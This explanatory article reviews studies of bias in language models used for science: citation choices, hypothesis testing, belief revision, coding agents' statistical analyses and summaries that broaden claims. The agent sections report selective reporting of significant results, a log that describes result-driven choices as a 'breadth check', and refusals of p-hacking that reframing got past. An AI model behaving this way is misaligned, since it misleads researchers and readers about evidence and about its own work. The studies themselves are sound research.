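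A citation may support a claim, dispute an earlier result or just supply background, and a bias towards famous papers could matter more for one of these uses than for another. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) compared models with human authors on this point. They took 1,746 papers from the main language-technology conferences of 2025 and removed almost 64,000 sentences containing citations, one at a time. For each gap, they gave the model the sentences before and after it, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite. The model had to name that many real papers and write a sentence to fill the gap.

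The six models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the missing sentences. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled each original and replacement sentence as supporting, contrasting with or mentioning the cited work.

For citations of the same type, the models generally chose papers 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the human choices. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest ratio and GPT-5.1 came next, at 3.6. The preference for famous work was strongest in supporting citations. It was much weaker in contrasting ones, where Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku even chose less cited papers than people did. The models also differed from people in how they cited and whom:

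| | Human authors | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting citations | 19% | 11–17% |
| Supporting citations | 21% | 20–41% |
| Citations of oneself or a direct co-author | 7–10% | 0.5–1.6% |
| Average co-author steps between citing and cited authors | 3.4 | 3.7–3.9 |

One of the papers concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking. It cited a 2024 study as evidence that language models do not do this in a useful way. When GPT-5.1 filled in the missing citation, it chose a 2023 paper by Michal Kosinski and wrote that language models can show this ability. Where people had written a contrasting citation, the models wrote a supporting one in 13% to 31% of cases, while the opposite change happened in only 4% to 8%.

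Two neighbouring sentences may not give a model enough context to indicate that criticism belongs between them. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on about 600 gaps, a third of which had originally contained a contrasting citation. GPT-5.1 wrote a contrasting sentence in about 10% of them, and this share hardly changed when it was given the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract. Live web search made no difference. The study did not report whether search led GPT-5.1 to cite less famous papers, so the test concerns only the tone of the citations.

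The percentages also depend on the judge. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled the sentences, the models' share of contrasting citations was lower, at 5% to 10%. Three people labelled a sample of 90 original sentences, and Gemini's label matched the majority's on 73% of them. They also labelled GPT-5.1's replacements for 77 of these sentences. By majority vote, contrasting citations fell from 26% to 18% and supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%. The labels from people and from both judges therefore show a change in the same direction, though its size is uncertain.

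Uneven matching is a harder problem, because the team could look up citation counts only for references that they found in a database. They found 87% of the human references, 82% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and only 40% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The main patterns persisted in the 12,556 gaps for which people and all six models each had at least one matched reference, but those may have been the easier gaps, where the relevant papers are well known. The results also come from one fast-moving field, and may differ in fields where a classic paper stays relevant for decades.

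Citing beyond an author's social circle may be an advantage, since researchers may cite colleagues out of loyalty or because they know no one else's work. However, Liu and colleagues did not tell the models who had written each paper, so the models had no way to favour the authors' friends. The larger experiment by Algaba and colleagues is more informative because its prompts included the authors' names, and GPT-4o still cited those authors' own work less often than they did. Some of the lost citations may have been good ones, since a researcher's collaborators often know the most about the problem. The co-author distances also cover only about a quarter of the human citations, because for most of the rest the team could not connect the authors through shared publications.

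### Choosing ten papers out of thirty

In all these experiments, a model could favour famous work simply because it could not recall anything else. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) removed the need for recall. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each prompt showed 30 of these papers, drawn at random, and asked for a short review or position piece that cited at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' surnames, reassigned the years at random and hid the journals and citation counts, so the model could not use these details to identify prestigious work.

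Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts. The newest included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each paper appeared about 30 times per model.

To judge whether the models agree, one needs to know how far they would agree by luck. Suppose two readers each draw ten of the same thirty papers from a hat. Each paper on the first reader's list has a 10 in 30 chance of being on the second reader's list too, so the two lists share

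10 × 10 / 30 = 3.3 papers

on average. They would share seven or more only about once in 200 tries. In the experiment, pairs of models shared about twice as many papers as chance predicts, or between six and seven out of ten.

All eleven models also agreed far more often than they would have by choosing independently. If each had independently chosen a third of the papers, all eleven would have ignored a given paper in about 1% of cases ((2/3)¹¹ ≈ 0.012) and chosen it in about five cases in a million. In fact, all eleven ignored the paper in 19% of cases and chose it in 2.5%.

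Alemohammad and colleagues also measured how concentrated the citations were. They ranked the 120 papers by how often each model cited them and calculated the share of citations that went to the top twelve. Random choices would give the top twelve 15.6% rather than 10%, because some papers are picked more often by chance and the ranking puts those first. The models gave them between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. A paper that appears 30 times, with a one in three chance of selection each time, has about a 1 in 190,000 chance of never being cited, so chance cannot explain the uncited papers.

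Some papers may have been better, in which case any informed reader would have chosen them. To test this, the researchers gave 53 of the same prompts to eight people who knew the field. The chance figures are higher than before because results from fewer prompts vary more by chance.

| On the same 53 prompts | Chance | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations going to the top twelve papers | 18.7% | 18.9% | 24.5–31.9% |
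| Papers that went uncited, out of 120 | 1.6 | 2 | 8–26 |

The experts' choices also matched the models' choices no more than chance predicts. The experts only selected papers, while the models wrote a text, but the models' choices were about as concentrated when they produced only a list.

This human comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison is little help in judging how experts differ from one another. The experts' choices were also statistically indistinguishable from random selection, which makes them a poor standard of quality. All 120 papers were relevant to the very broad topic in the prompt, so there may have been no right answer. The experiment therefore shows that the models shared a preference that these experts did not have, but it does not show that the models chose worse papers.

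The models tended to favour papers about the core methods of knowledge distillation over papers that applied it to areas such as speech or video. Every paper had between 50 and 500 citations, so the results don't show that the models prefer famous work. Rewording the abstracts hardly changed GPT-5 mini's preferences. When the researchers paired the titles and abstracts with different invented authors and years, the preferences followed the titles and abstracts.

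The models may have learned from their training data which work the field considers central, or they may rely on similar features of an abstract to judge its importance. One later result slightly favours the first explanation. The researchers added papers written by models, which could not have been in any model's training data. Across several models, the correlation between preferences was 0.68 for the real papers but only 0.20 for the machine-written ones. However, machine-written papers also differ less from one another, which could itself lower the correlation. Alemohammad and colleagues leave the question open.

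Hiding the authors' names matters, because names alone can affect a model's choices. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) tested four models, all now out of date, on the real references of 660 articles from 22 fields, with male or female names in place of the true authors' names. When one gender outnumbered the other in the list, GPT-4o chose papers with male names more often than the same papers with female names. With equal numbers, none of the models showed a significant preference. GPT-4o-mini and the two Claude models showed no consistent preference for men, though the Claude models also favoured the majority in longer lists where most names were male.

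### Why better search and more models don't solve the problem

A search tool can show a model papers it could never have recalled, so it should reduce the part of the bias that comes from memory. But it cannot correct bias in how the model chooses among the papers it is shown. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, every paper was equally likely to appear in a prompt, which is fairer than any real search engine, and the models still cited some papers far more than others.

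This result depended on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from chance. A shared preference has little effect when models can cite nearly every paper, but it matters in a short review or when a researcher asks which ten papers to read first.

Using models from several companies only partly cancels out their individual preferences for certain papers. If two reviews each cited ten of the 120 papers at random, they would share an average of 0.83 papers (10 × 10 / 120). When the same model writes both reviews, they share about 1.33 on average, an excess of 0.50. When the reviews come from all eleven models in equal numbers, the excess falls to 0.36, a reduction of 28%. If the models' preferences had been unrelated, the excess would have fallen by more than 90%.

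The correlation between models' preferences was 0.63 to 0.70 across companies, almost as high as the 0.77 to 0.83 within them. Alemohammad and colleagues searched for the mixture of models with the least excess overlap. The best mixture used only three of the eleven models and still had about 55% of the average model's excess. The least concentrated model alone had 60%, so most of the improvement came from choosing that model rather than from combining models.

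Because models share this preference, even a careful researcher can be misled by comparing reading lists from two companies' models. She might find that six or seven of the ten papers on the first list also appear on the second, and conclude that these must be the important ones. If both models learned the preference from similar training text, the overlap is much weaker evidence of importance than it would be if they had judged the papers independently.

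### Whether science is narrowing

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett made a broader argument about this danger in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024). They argue that AI appeals to scientists because they hope it can read more papers than anyone has time for, stand in for human participants, analyse very large datasets and judge research without human prejudice. Scientists who trust it for these reasons may gradually turn to the questions and methods that suit it best. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a monoculture in farming, where a single crop is efficient to grow but one disease can destroy it all.

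They also argue that scientists would find it hard to notice the change, because of three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth:** scientists believe they understand something better than they do, because a tool has supplied an explanation.
- **Exploratory breadth:** they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, but are considering only those that the tools can test.
- **Objectivity:** they believe that a tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers.

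Scientists might then produce more while understanding less. The citation experiments fit the second illusion well, with papers in place of hypotheses. Every paper on a model's list can be real and relevant, but readers can't tell from the list which papers are missing. This puts them in much the same position as the users Batista and Griffiths described, who mistook a chatbot's examples for a fair sample.

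Messeri and Crockett base their warning on research about how people share and trust knowledge, and they did not measure what AI has done to science. The effect of these tools also depends on how researchers found papers before. Researchers already favour famous papers and cite people they know. Someone who used to cite mainly her own collaborators may read more widely with a model's help, while someone who used to search a database thoroughly may read less.

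Evidence from published work is still mixed. Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that AI tools increase the impact of individual scientists but narrow the range of topics scientists collectively study. Their analysis covers AI tools of all kinds, many of them older than chatbots, so it cannot show language models' effect on citations. By contrast, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied papers in three preprint repositories and concluded in *Science* in 2025 that using language models leads authors to discover more diverse earlier literature. The two results are compatible, because a scientist can cite a wider range of papers while working on a more popular topic. Neither study is an experiment, and scientists who adopt AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

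A rise in citations to famous papers would not by itself show that language models caused it. Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen reported in 2021 that citations were becoming more concentrated, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers would need to know which references the models had supplied, and they can't tell that from a real reference alone.

Copying references from a model is clearly detectable only when the references are invented. Niimi cites a count of nearly 300 papers accepted at the main language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that cite at least one nonexistent work, with the number rising quickly. Some authors evidently copy references from models without looking them up, and they have presumably copied real but unrepresentative ones too. Liu and colleagues took their human baseline from the 2025 meetings of the same conferences. If some of those citations came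 from models, the true difference between people and models is probably larger than the measured one.

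## Whether models look for evidence against their own hypotheses

After finding the right papers, a scientist still has to test her own idea, and she can bias the result by choosing tests that are likely to support it. Many models scored low for confirmation bias on vignettes, but they could still choose tests this way, because a vignette supplies the evidence, whereas a researcher has to decide repeatedly what to collect.

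### Judging evidence and gathering it

A vignette includes the objection that should change the model's judgement, but a model investigating its own hypothesis has to come up with that objection itself. It must think of a case in which the hypothesis would fail, test that case, interpret the result and decide whether to continue.

Mistakes can also build up over many turns. If a model runs a test that would succeed whether or not its hypothesis is true, the success stays in the conversation and makes the hypothesis look better supported, so the next test is likely to start from the same hypothesis. The model could judge every result correctly and still never collect the evidence that would refute its hypothesis.

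### Wason's number task with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues studied how models gather evidence, using a version of Wason's number task. Each game starts with three whole numbers between −99 and 100 that fit a hidden rule. The model alternates between guessing the rule and proposing three new numbers, for up to 45 tests. It is told whether the new numbers fit, but not whether its guess is right. Each starting triple fits four different rules, so the model cannot infer the hidden one from the starting triple alone. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime numbers", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "no number larger than the one before". The test set paired each of 20 starting triples with each of its four rules, which gave 80 games per model. A model succeeded if any of its guesses matched the hidden rule.

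In one of the paper's example games, the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even, and the starting triple is 12, −36, −36. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2-4-4 and then 4-6-6, is told that both fit the hidden rule, and repeats its guess. Both triples also fit the guess, so more tests like these could not distinguish it from the hidden rule.

Another example begins with the same triple and the same guess, but the model then tests 2-4-6, which doesn't fit its guess. The triple fits the hidden rule, so the guess is wrong, and the model switches to "all three numbers are even". It then tests 2-4-5, which doesn't fit the hidden rule, as the new guess predicts. This example uses a modified prompt that also asks for a rule covering the triples that don't fit, so it illustrates good testing rather than what models do without that request.

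The unsuccessful model could also have refuted its guess with a positive test, such as 3-5-5. The second and third numbers are equal, but the numbers are odd, so the answer would have been "no". The model's tests were uninformative because the numbers in them all happened to be even as well.

Jhaveri and colleagues nevertheless used Wason's ratio of conflicting to agreeing tests. They report eleven models, but three of these are the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off.

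| Model | Success, no reasoning | Ratio, no reasoning | Success, reasoning | Ratio, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | – | – | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | – | – | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 73% | 0.66 |

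All the ratios are below 1, so every model ran more tests that agreed with its guess than tests that conflicted with it. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B found the rule more often, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, or from one conflicting test in three to about one in eight. The rise in success was only six or seven games out of 80 and could be chance, but both smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way. Reasoning may have helped the models work out what their results implied without helping them choose better tests.

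Within each mode, models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but this doesn't show that fairer testing caused the success. The count for each game stops at the first correct guess, so failed games probably supply most of the tests, and a model stuck on a wrong guess may keep producing tests that agree with it, lowering its ratio. Prompts encouraging the models to test opposites usually raised both the ratio and the success rate, which is better evidence of a causal link.

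Klayman and Ha's objection to counting positive tests also applies to some of these games. Only nine whole numbers in the permitted range are cubes, so fewer than one triple in 10,000 fits the hidden rule "all cube numbers". If a model guessed "at least one odd number", almost any triple that fit its guess would show that the guess was wrong. In such a game, a low ratio could result from a sensible method.

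The comparison with Wason's students is loose. Eventually, 21 of the 29 students (72%) found his rule, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73%. But the students faced one rule and the models faced 16, some of them much harder to guess. Unlike the students, the models had to guess after every test and never learned whether a guess was right. Wason also averaged the ratios of individual students, while Jhaveri and colleagues pooled the tests from all games. They did not try their version of the task on people, so their results cannot show whether models test their guesses less fairly than people do.

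Six of the eight models also played a game that is closer to a laboratory experiment. Some of the objects in the game are "blickets", which turn on a machine when placed on it. Depending on the rule, the machine needs either one blicket or all of them. The model chooses which objects to try and must identify both the blickets and the rule. Success ranged from 11% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 80% for QwQ-32B. Reasoning again lowered Qwen3-32B's ratio, from 1.00 to 0.54, but this time its success rate also fell, from 64% to 57%. Jhaveri and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, which have since been replaced.

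### Revising a belief when evidence arrives

Finding a counterexample helps only if the model then revises its conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models do this by giving them evidence one fact at a time. Its conversations use general rules that allow exceptions. In one of the classic problems behind the test, heavy blocks are normally on the table and block A is heavy, so block A is presumably on the table. If a later fact shows that block A is an exception, the model should withdraw that conclusion. The test itself uses invented words such as "Kitylu" so that models cannot answer from memory, and a program works out the correct answer after each new fact. The main set contains 900 conversations.

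Sadhu and colleagues looked at the turns after a model had accepted the hypothesis by answering "yes". They measured the gap between its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis and its accuracy when the next fact defeated it, subtracting the second from the first. A model that handled both equally well would have a gap of 0. One that kept answering "yes" whether the next fact supported or defeated the hypothesis would have a gap of 1.

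The team tested nine models, one of them with reasoning both on and off, on two kinds of problem. Default problems involve chains of rules with exceptions, like the one about the blocks. Inheritance problems ask whether members of a category share a property of the wider category. The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. GPT-5-mini made no errors on supporting facts in the inheritance problems, which is apparently why the count is 19 and not 20. The table shows some of the gaps.

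| Model | Default problems | Inheritance problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.01 | 0.07 |

When given a defeating fact on the default problems, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time. Some models identified contrary evidence but did not use it in their conclusions. GPT-5-mini correctly classified a defeating fact as weakening the hypothesis 95% of the time, but reached the right conclusion only 20% of the time. Qwen3-32B's gap of 0.01 with reasoning on, one of the 17 significant gaps, is too small to matter.

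The gap may not measure confirmation bias alone. The correct answer stays "yes" after a supporting fact but changes after a defeating one, so a model that tended to answer "yes" or repeat its last answer would also show a gap. The gap includes no cases in which the model had rejected a hypothesis and new evidence then supported it, which the researchers would need to rule this out. On the default problems, models first answered whether the hypothesis held and then what effect the new fact had. When the researchers reversed the two questions, Qwen3-32B's gap without reasoning also rose, from 0.67 to 0.82. The study had no human participants.

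Reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap in DERELAB but lowered the same model's ratio in the number task, probably because the tasks require different things. In DERELAB, the conversation contains everything the model needs, and it can reach the answer by applying the rules step by step. In the number task, a model can reason at length about its earlier results without thinking of a test that might prove it wrong. The two studies agree on the more comparable measure, since reasoning also raised Qwen3-32B's success in the number task. But reasoning doesn't guarantee fair revision, because GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers.

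### One dataset, opposite expectations

Statistical analysis requires both skills, because an analyst chooses which tests to run and then decides what the results mean. Researchers now give much of this work to coding agents, models that can open files, write and run programs, and revise their own work. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used such agents.

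Several experiments use a dataset that human researchers have also analysed. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues reported the results of 73 research teams that had used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. George Borjas and Breznau later found that teams' results tended to match their own views on immigration.

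Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave this question to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt included a short paragraph describing the agent as someone who held one view or the other about immigration, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two groups' average reported effects differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 difference among 42 human teams with a stated position.

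By that measure, the agents showed a slightly weaker form of the human bias. But the gap in z-scores, which measure an estimate's distance from zero in standard errors, was 5.7 for the agents and only 0.6 for the human teams. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a figure in the same paper implies a gap of 4.2 for the agents, but even that is seven times the human gap. The experiment can therefore be used to argue either that agents reproduce the human bias or that they amplify it, depending on the measure.

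In the agents' logs, the two groups' results were almost the same in the first round. They diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when each agent picked one model to report. Two agents with opposite views found nearly the same negative estimate. One treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The other wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and added controls. Either response could be defensible, which makes the bias hard to detect in a finished report. Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Of 40 sampled reports, 31 were approved by a majority of their human expert reviewers.

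Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original prompts and corrected data. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents assigned an anti-immigration view reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 assigned a pro-immigration view reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

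Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also found little effect of a stated belief. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy moved their average estimate by 0.001 standard deviations, from −0.008 to −0.007. Human teams opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

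### Instructions to find support

Asking an agent to look for support had a much larger effect than giving it a belief. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Before this instruction, both agents were close to the rate among human teams in the original study, where 8 of 72 declared support.

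Claude Code's conclusions, and how it reached them, changed much more than its estimates. The average share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%. In 12 of the 20 runs, its plan did not say what results would count as support, and at least ten of those runs ended in a supportive verdict.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, similarly found that encouraging models to seek a result affected their conclusions more than leading them to expect it. They collected nearly 5,000 analyses from two Claude 4.5 models and two Qwen3 models, using three datasets and five versions of the prompt. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible changed the conclusions only modestly. But when the prompt encouraged the agent to search for a specification that supported the hypothesis, the share of analyses supporting it was 34 to 66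 percentage points higher than when the prompt called the hypothesis implausible.

An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses written under the most aggressive prompt, compared with 23% of those under the neutral one. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed but did not eliminate the difference in conclusions. One of the datasets came from a study in which 29 human teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do and nine did not, so analysts can disagree widely even without an aggressive prompt.

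These agents were following instructions, so their behaviour is not evidence that they are biased themselves. It does show how easily a researcher could use an agent to act on her own bias. Agents' refusals offer only partial protection against this. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Samuel Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents analysed data from four published studies with little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds that this would be scientific misconduct. But when the same request was presented as a way to report uncertainty, they searched systematically through alternative analyses.

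### Picking the most striking result

A more ordinary request can also lead to selective reporting. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial with 2,000 participants in which an employment programme had no effect on any outcome. They gave agents the data and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. They also asked the agents to explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the result.

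A result counts as significant if data at least as extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time without a real effect. An agent that chose its analysis before seeing the data should therefore report a significant result in about 5% of these trials. The actual rates were much higher:

- Claude Opus 5.5: 54%
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 74%
- GPT-6.1-Sol: 88%
- GPT-6-Luna: 98%

The data had nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured twice. If an analyst tested all 18 measurements and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Opus's rate is close to that. The other agents' rates are higher, which suggests that they also searched through subgroups or different sets of control variables, as the prompt allowed.

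The analyses were sound on their own. When the researchers applied GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses to new datasets with no effect, they gave significant results only 4% to 6% of the time. The problem was selection bias, because each report presented the best of many analyses as if it were the only one. Some agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

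Gunsilius and colleagues measured the selection directly by running GPT-6-Luna again on random subsets of each dataset. It chose its original analysis in 10% of the subsets where that analysis looked at least as significant as it had in the first run, but in only 0.3% of the other subsets. They did not give the task to human analysts, so we cannot tell from these rates whether agents select more than people would.

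This selection does not always favour what the user believes. In another test, GPT-6-Luna received the immigration data and a request from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent tried six measures of support for welfare and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", the opposite of what the think tank would have wanted. In its log, it described the extra regressions as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But when the researchers reran it on subsets of the countries, it chose that analysis about 2.4 times as often when the result was significant as it did overall. The agent appears to have favoured a strong result over one that suited the user, which is a different error from confirmation bias.

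Not every agent selected its results in every setting. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for the most statistically compelling finding in data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selection and declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 analyses. It recognised the study in almost a fifth of its runs, but the result was nearly the same after the researchers disguised the data. On the simulated trial, however, the same model reported a significant result 74% of the time.

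Balani and Panda gave the model finished summaries of results, so it had no analysis to choose. They varied only the request and had another model judge the 480 reports. Asking for the strongest possible positive case almost never produced a false claim of an effect. When the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 reports under this request misstated the result, mostly by treating it as good evidence of no effect. A request for brutal criticism did more harm, with 29 of 30 reports casting unjustified doubt on a genuine effect. The comparison suggests that a request for a positive finding does most of its harm while the agent can still choose among analyses.

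People select their results too. Miao and colleagues combined 4,392 acceptable analyses that their agents ran on the immigration data and checked where the human teams' results fell among them. Among significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 17% of the agents' were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses. People may have reported more selectively than the agents, but the teams could also have used methods the agents never tried, since their results were compared only with the agents' analyses.

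A researcher can also select results herself by running an agent many times and reporting only the best run. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 10% of runs under the neutral prompt. At that rate, 20 runs would have an 88% chance of producing at least one supportive report (1 − 0.9²⁰). The agents that Miao and colleagues used took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 per run.

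## How models summarise findings, diagnose patients and rate research

Researchers and clinicians now use models to help summarise findings, diagnose patients and rate research. Experts also exaggerate findings, misjudge cases and favour famous colleagues, so a model's errors are hard to interpret without comparing them with the errors people make on the same material.

### How a summary widens a claim

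A summary can contain no false number and still claim more than the study did. The table shortens an invented result in three steps.

| Wording | What changed |
|---|---|
| "Among 240 adults with mild insomnia, those who took magnesium for six weeks fell asleep 11 minutes sooner than those who took a placebo." | Original |
| "Adults with insomnia who took magnesium fell asleep sooner." | The severity, the duration, the placebo and the size of the effect are gone |
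| "Magnesium helps people with insomnia fall asleep." | The claim is in the present tense and no longer concerns only the people in the trial |
| "People with insomnia should take magnesium." | A finding has become advice |

The third sentence is what linguists call a generic, a statement about a category with no word such as "some" or "most" to show how much of the category it covers. A reader could take it to mean a few people with insomnia or nearly all of them. Someone with severe insomnia could reasonably think it applied to her, although the trial included nobody with a severe case.

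Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for three changes that broaden a claim: replacing a quantified claim with a generic one, changing past tense to present, and turning a description into a recommendation. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading journals in science and medicine, and 100 full articles on clinical studies. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary's conclusion as generalised if the summary contained at least one of these broad claims. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know which texts came from models, checked 100 of them and largely agreed.

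One real example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract reported that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

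### How often it happens

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' 100 summaries contained one for each type of request.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
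| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the last three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. They subtracted the 20 abstracts that were already broad from each count, so DeepSeek's 46 becomes 26 and Llama's 93 becomes 73. The result is the number of conclusions a model broadened minus the number it narrowed. With the plain request, for example, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed 3, which leaves 45.

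Newer models generally did worse than older ones, but not in every family. Claude 2 produced 19 generalised summaries, almost the same number as the abstracts, and no Claude model differed significantly from the originals. The preview version of ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, well below ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers and so teach models to drop qualifications. They did not test this, and it would not by itself explain why Claude, which is also fine-tuned, behaved differently.

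The summaries of the 100 full articles were compared with summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The ratio between the rates is smaller than the ratio between the odds. If 40% of the experts' summaries had been generalised, for example, the odds would have been 40 to 60, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give a rate of 76% for the models, which is less than twice as high.

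The ratio also combines very different models. The odds were about twice the experts' for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through its API, and 29 times the experts' for DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee gave the full articles only to these two models and ChatGPT-4o, so 4.85 covers only three of the ten models. The comparison with people leaves out Claude, the most faithful family on the abstracts.

### Asking for accuracy

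Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the abstracts, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the effect may resemble the way people think about something more when they try not to. A simpler explanation is that a model may not treat a change of tense as an inaccuracy. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made generalised conclusions more likely.

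Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had more success with more specific instructions. They measured whether a rewritten sentence sounded more or less certain than the original, rather than how many people it covered. When five models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper reports, the certainty changed in 64.3% of cases. The share fell to 41.9% when the prompt told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. With the instruction to preserve certainty, the models raised it about as often as they lowered it, so the average bias nearly disappeared even though many individual sentences still changed.

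### Whether a broader summary is a mistake

The psychologist Matt Grawitch objects to calling all these changes errors. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, he argues that abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write. Readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, and the discussion sections of papers routinely go further than the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee marked as too broad. In his view, their study measures how closely summaries follow the original wording but doesn't establish which broader claims are unreasonable.

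Their examples partly support him. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, a change few readers would object to. Another abstract reported that a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries was safe and "could be performed successfully", and DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Both changes count equally in the total, but whether surgeons can carry out a procedure and whether it helps patients are separate questions, and a doctor needs to know which one the study addressed.

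Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many generalisations are justified, and they did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims. They reply that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original. The digest for clinicians is also evidence that summaries need not generalise, because its writers stayed close to the articles even though they were writing for practical use. However, they were experts writing for other experts, and a press officer or science journalist might have broadened the findings as much as the models did.

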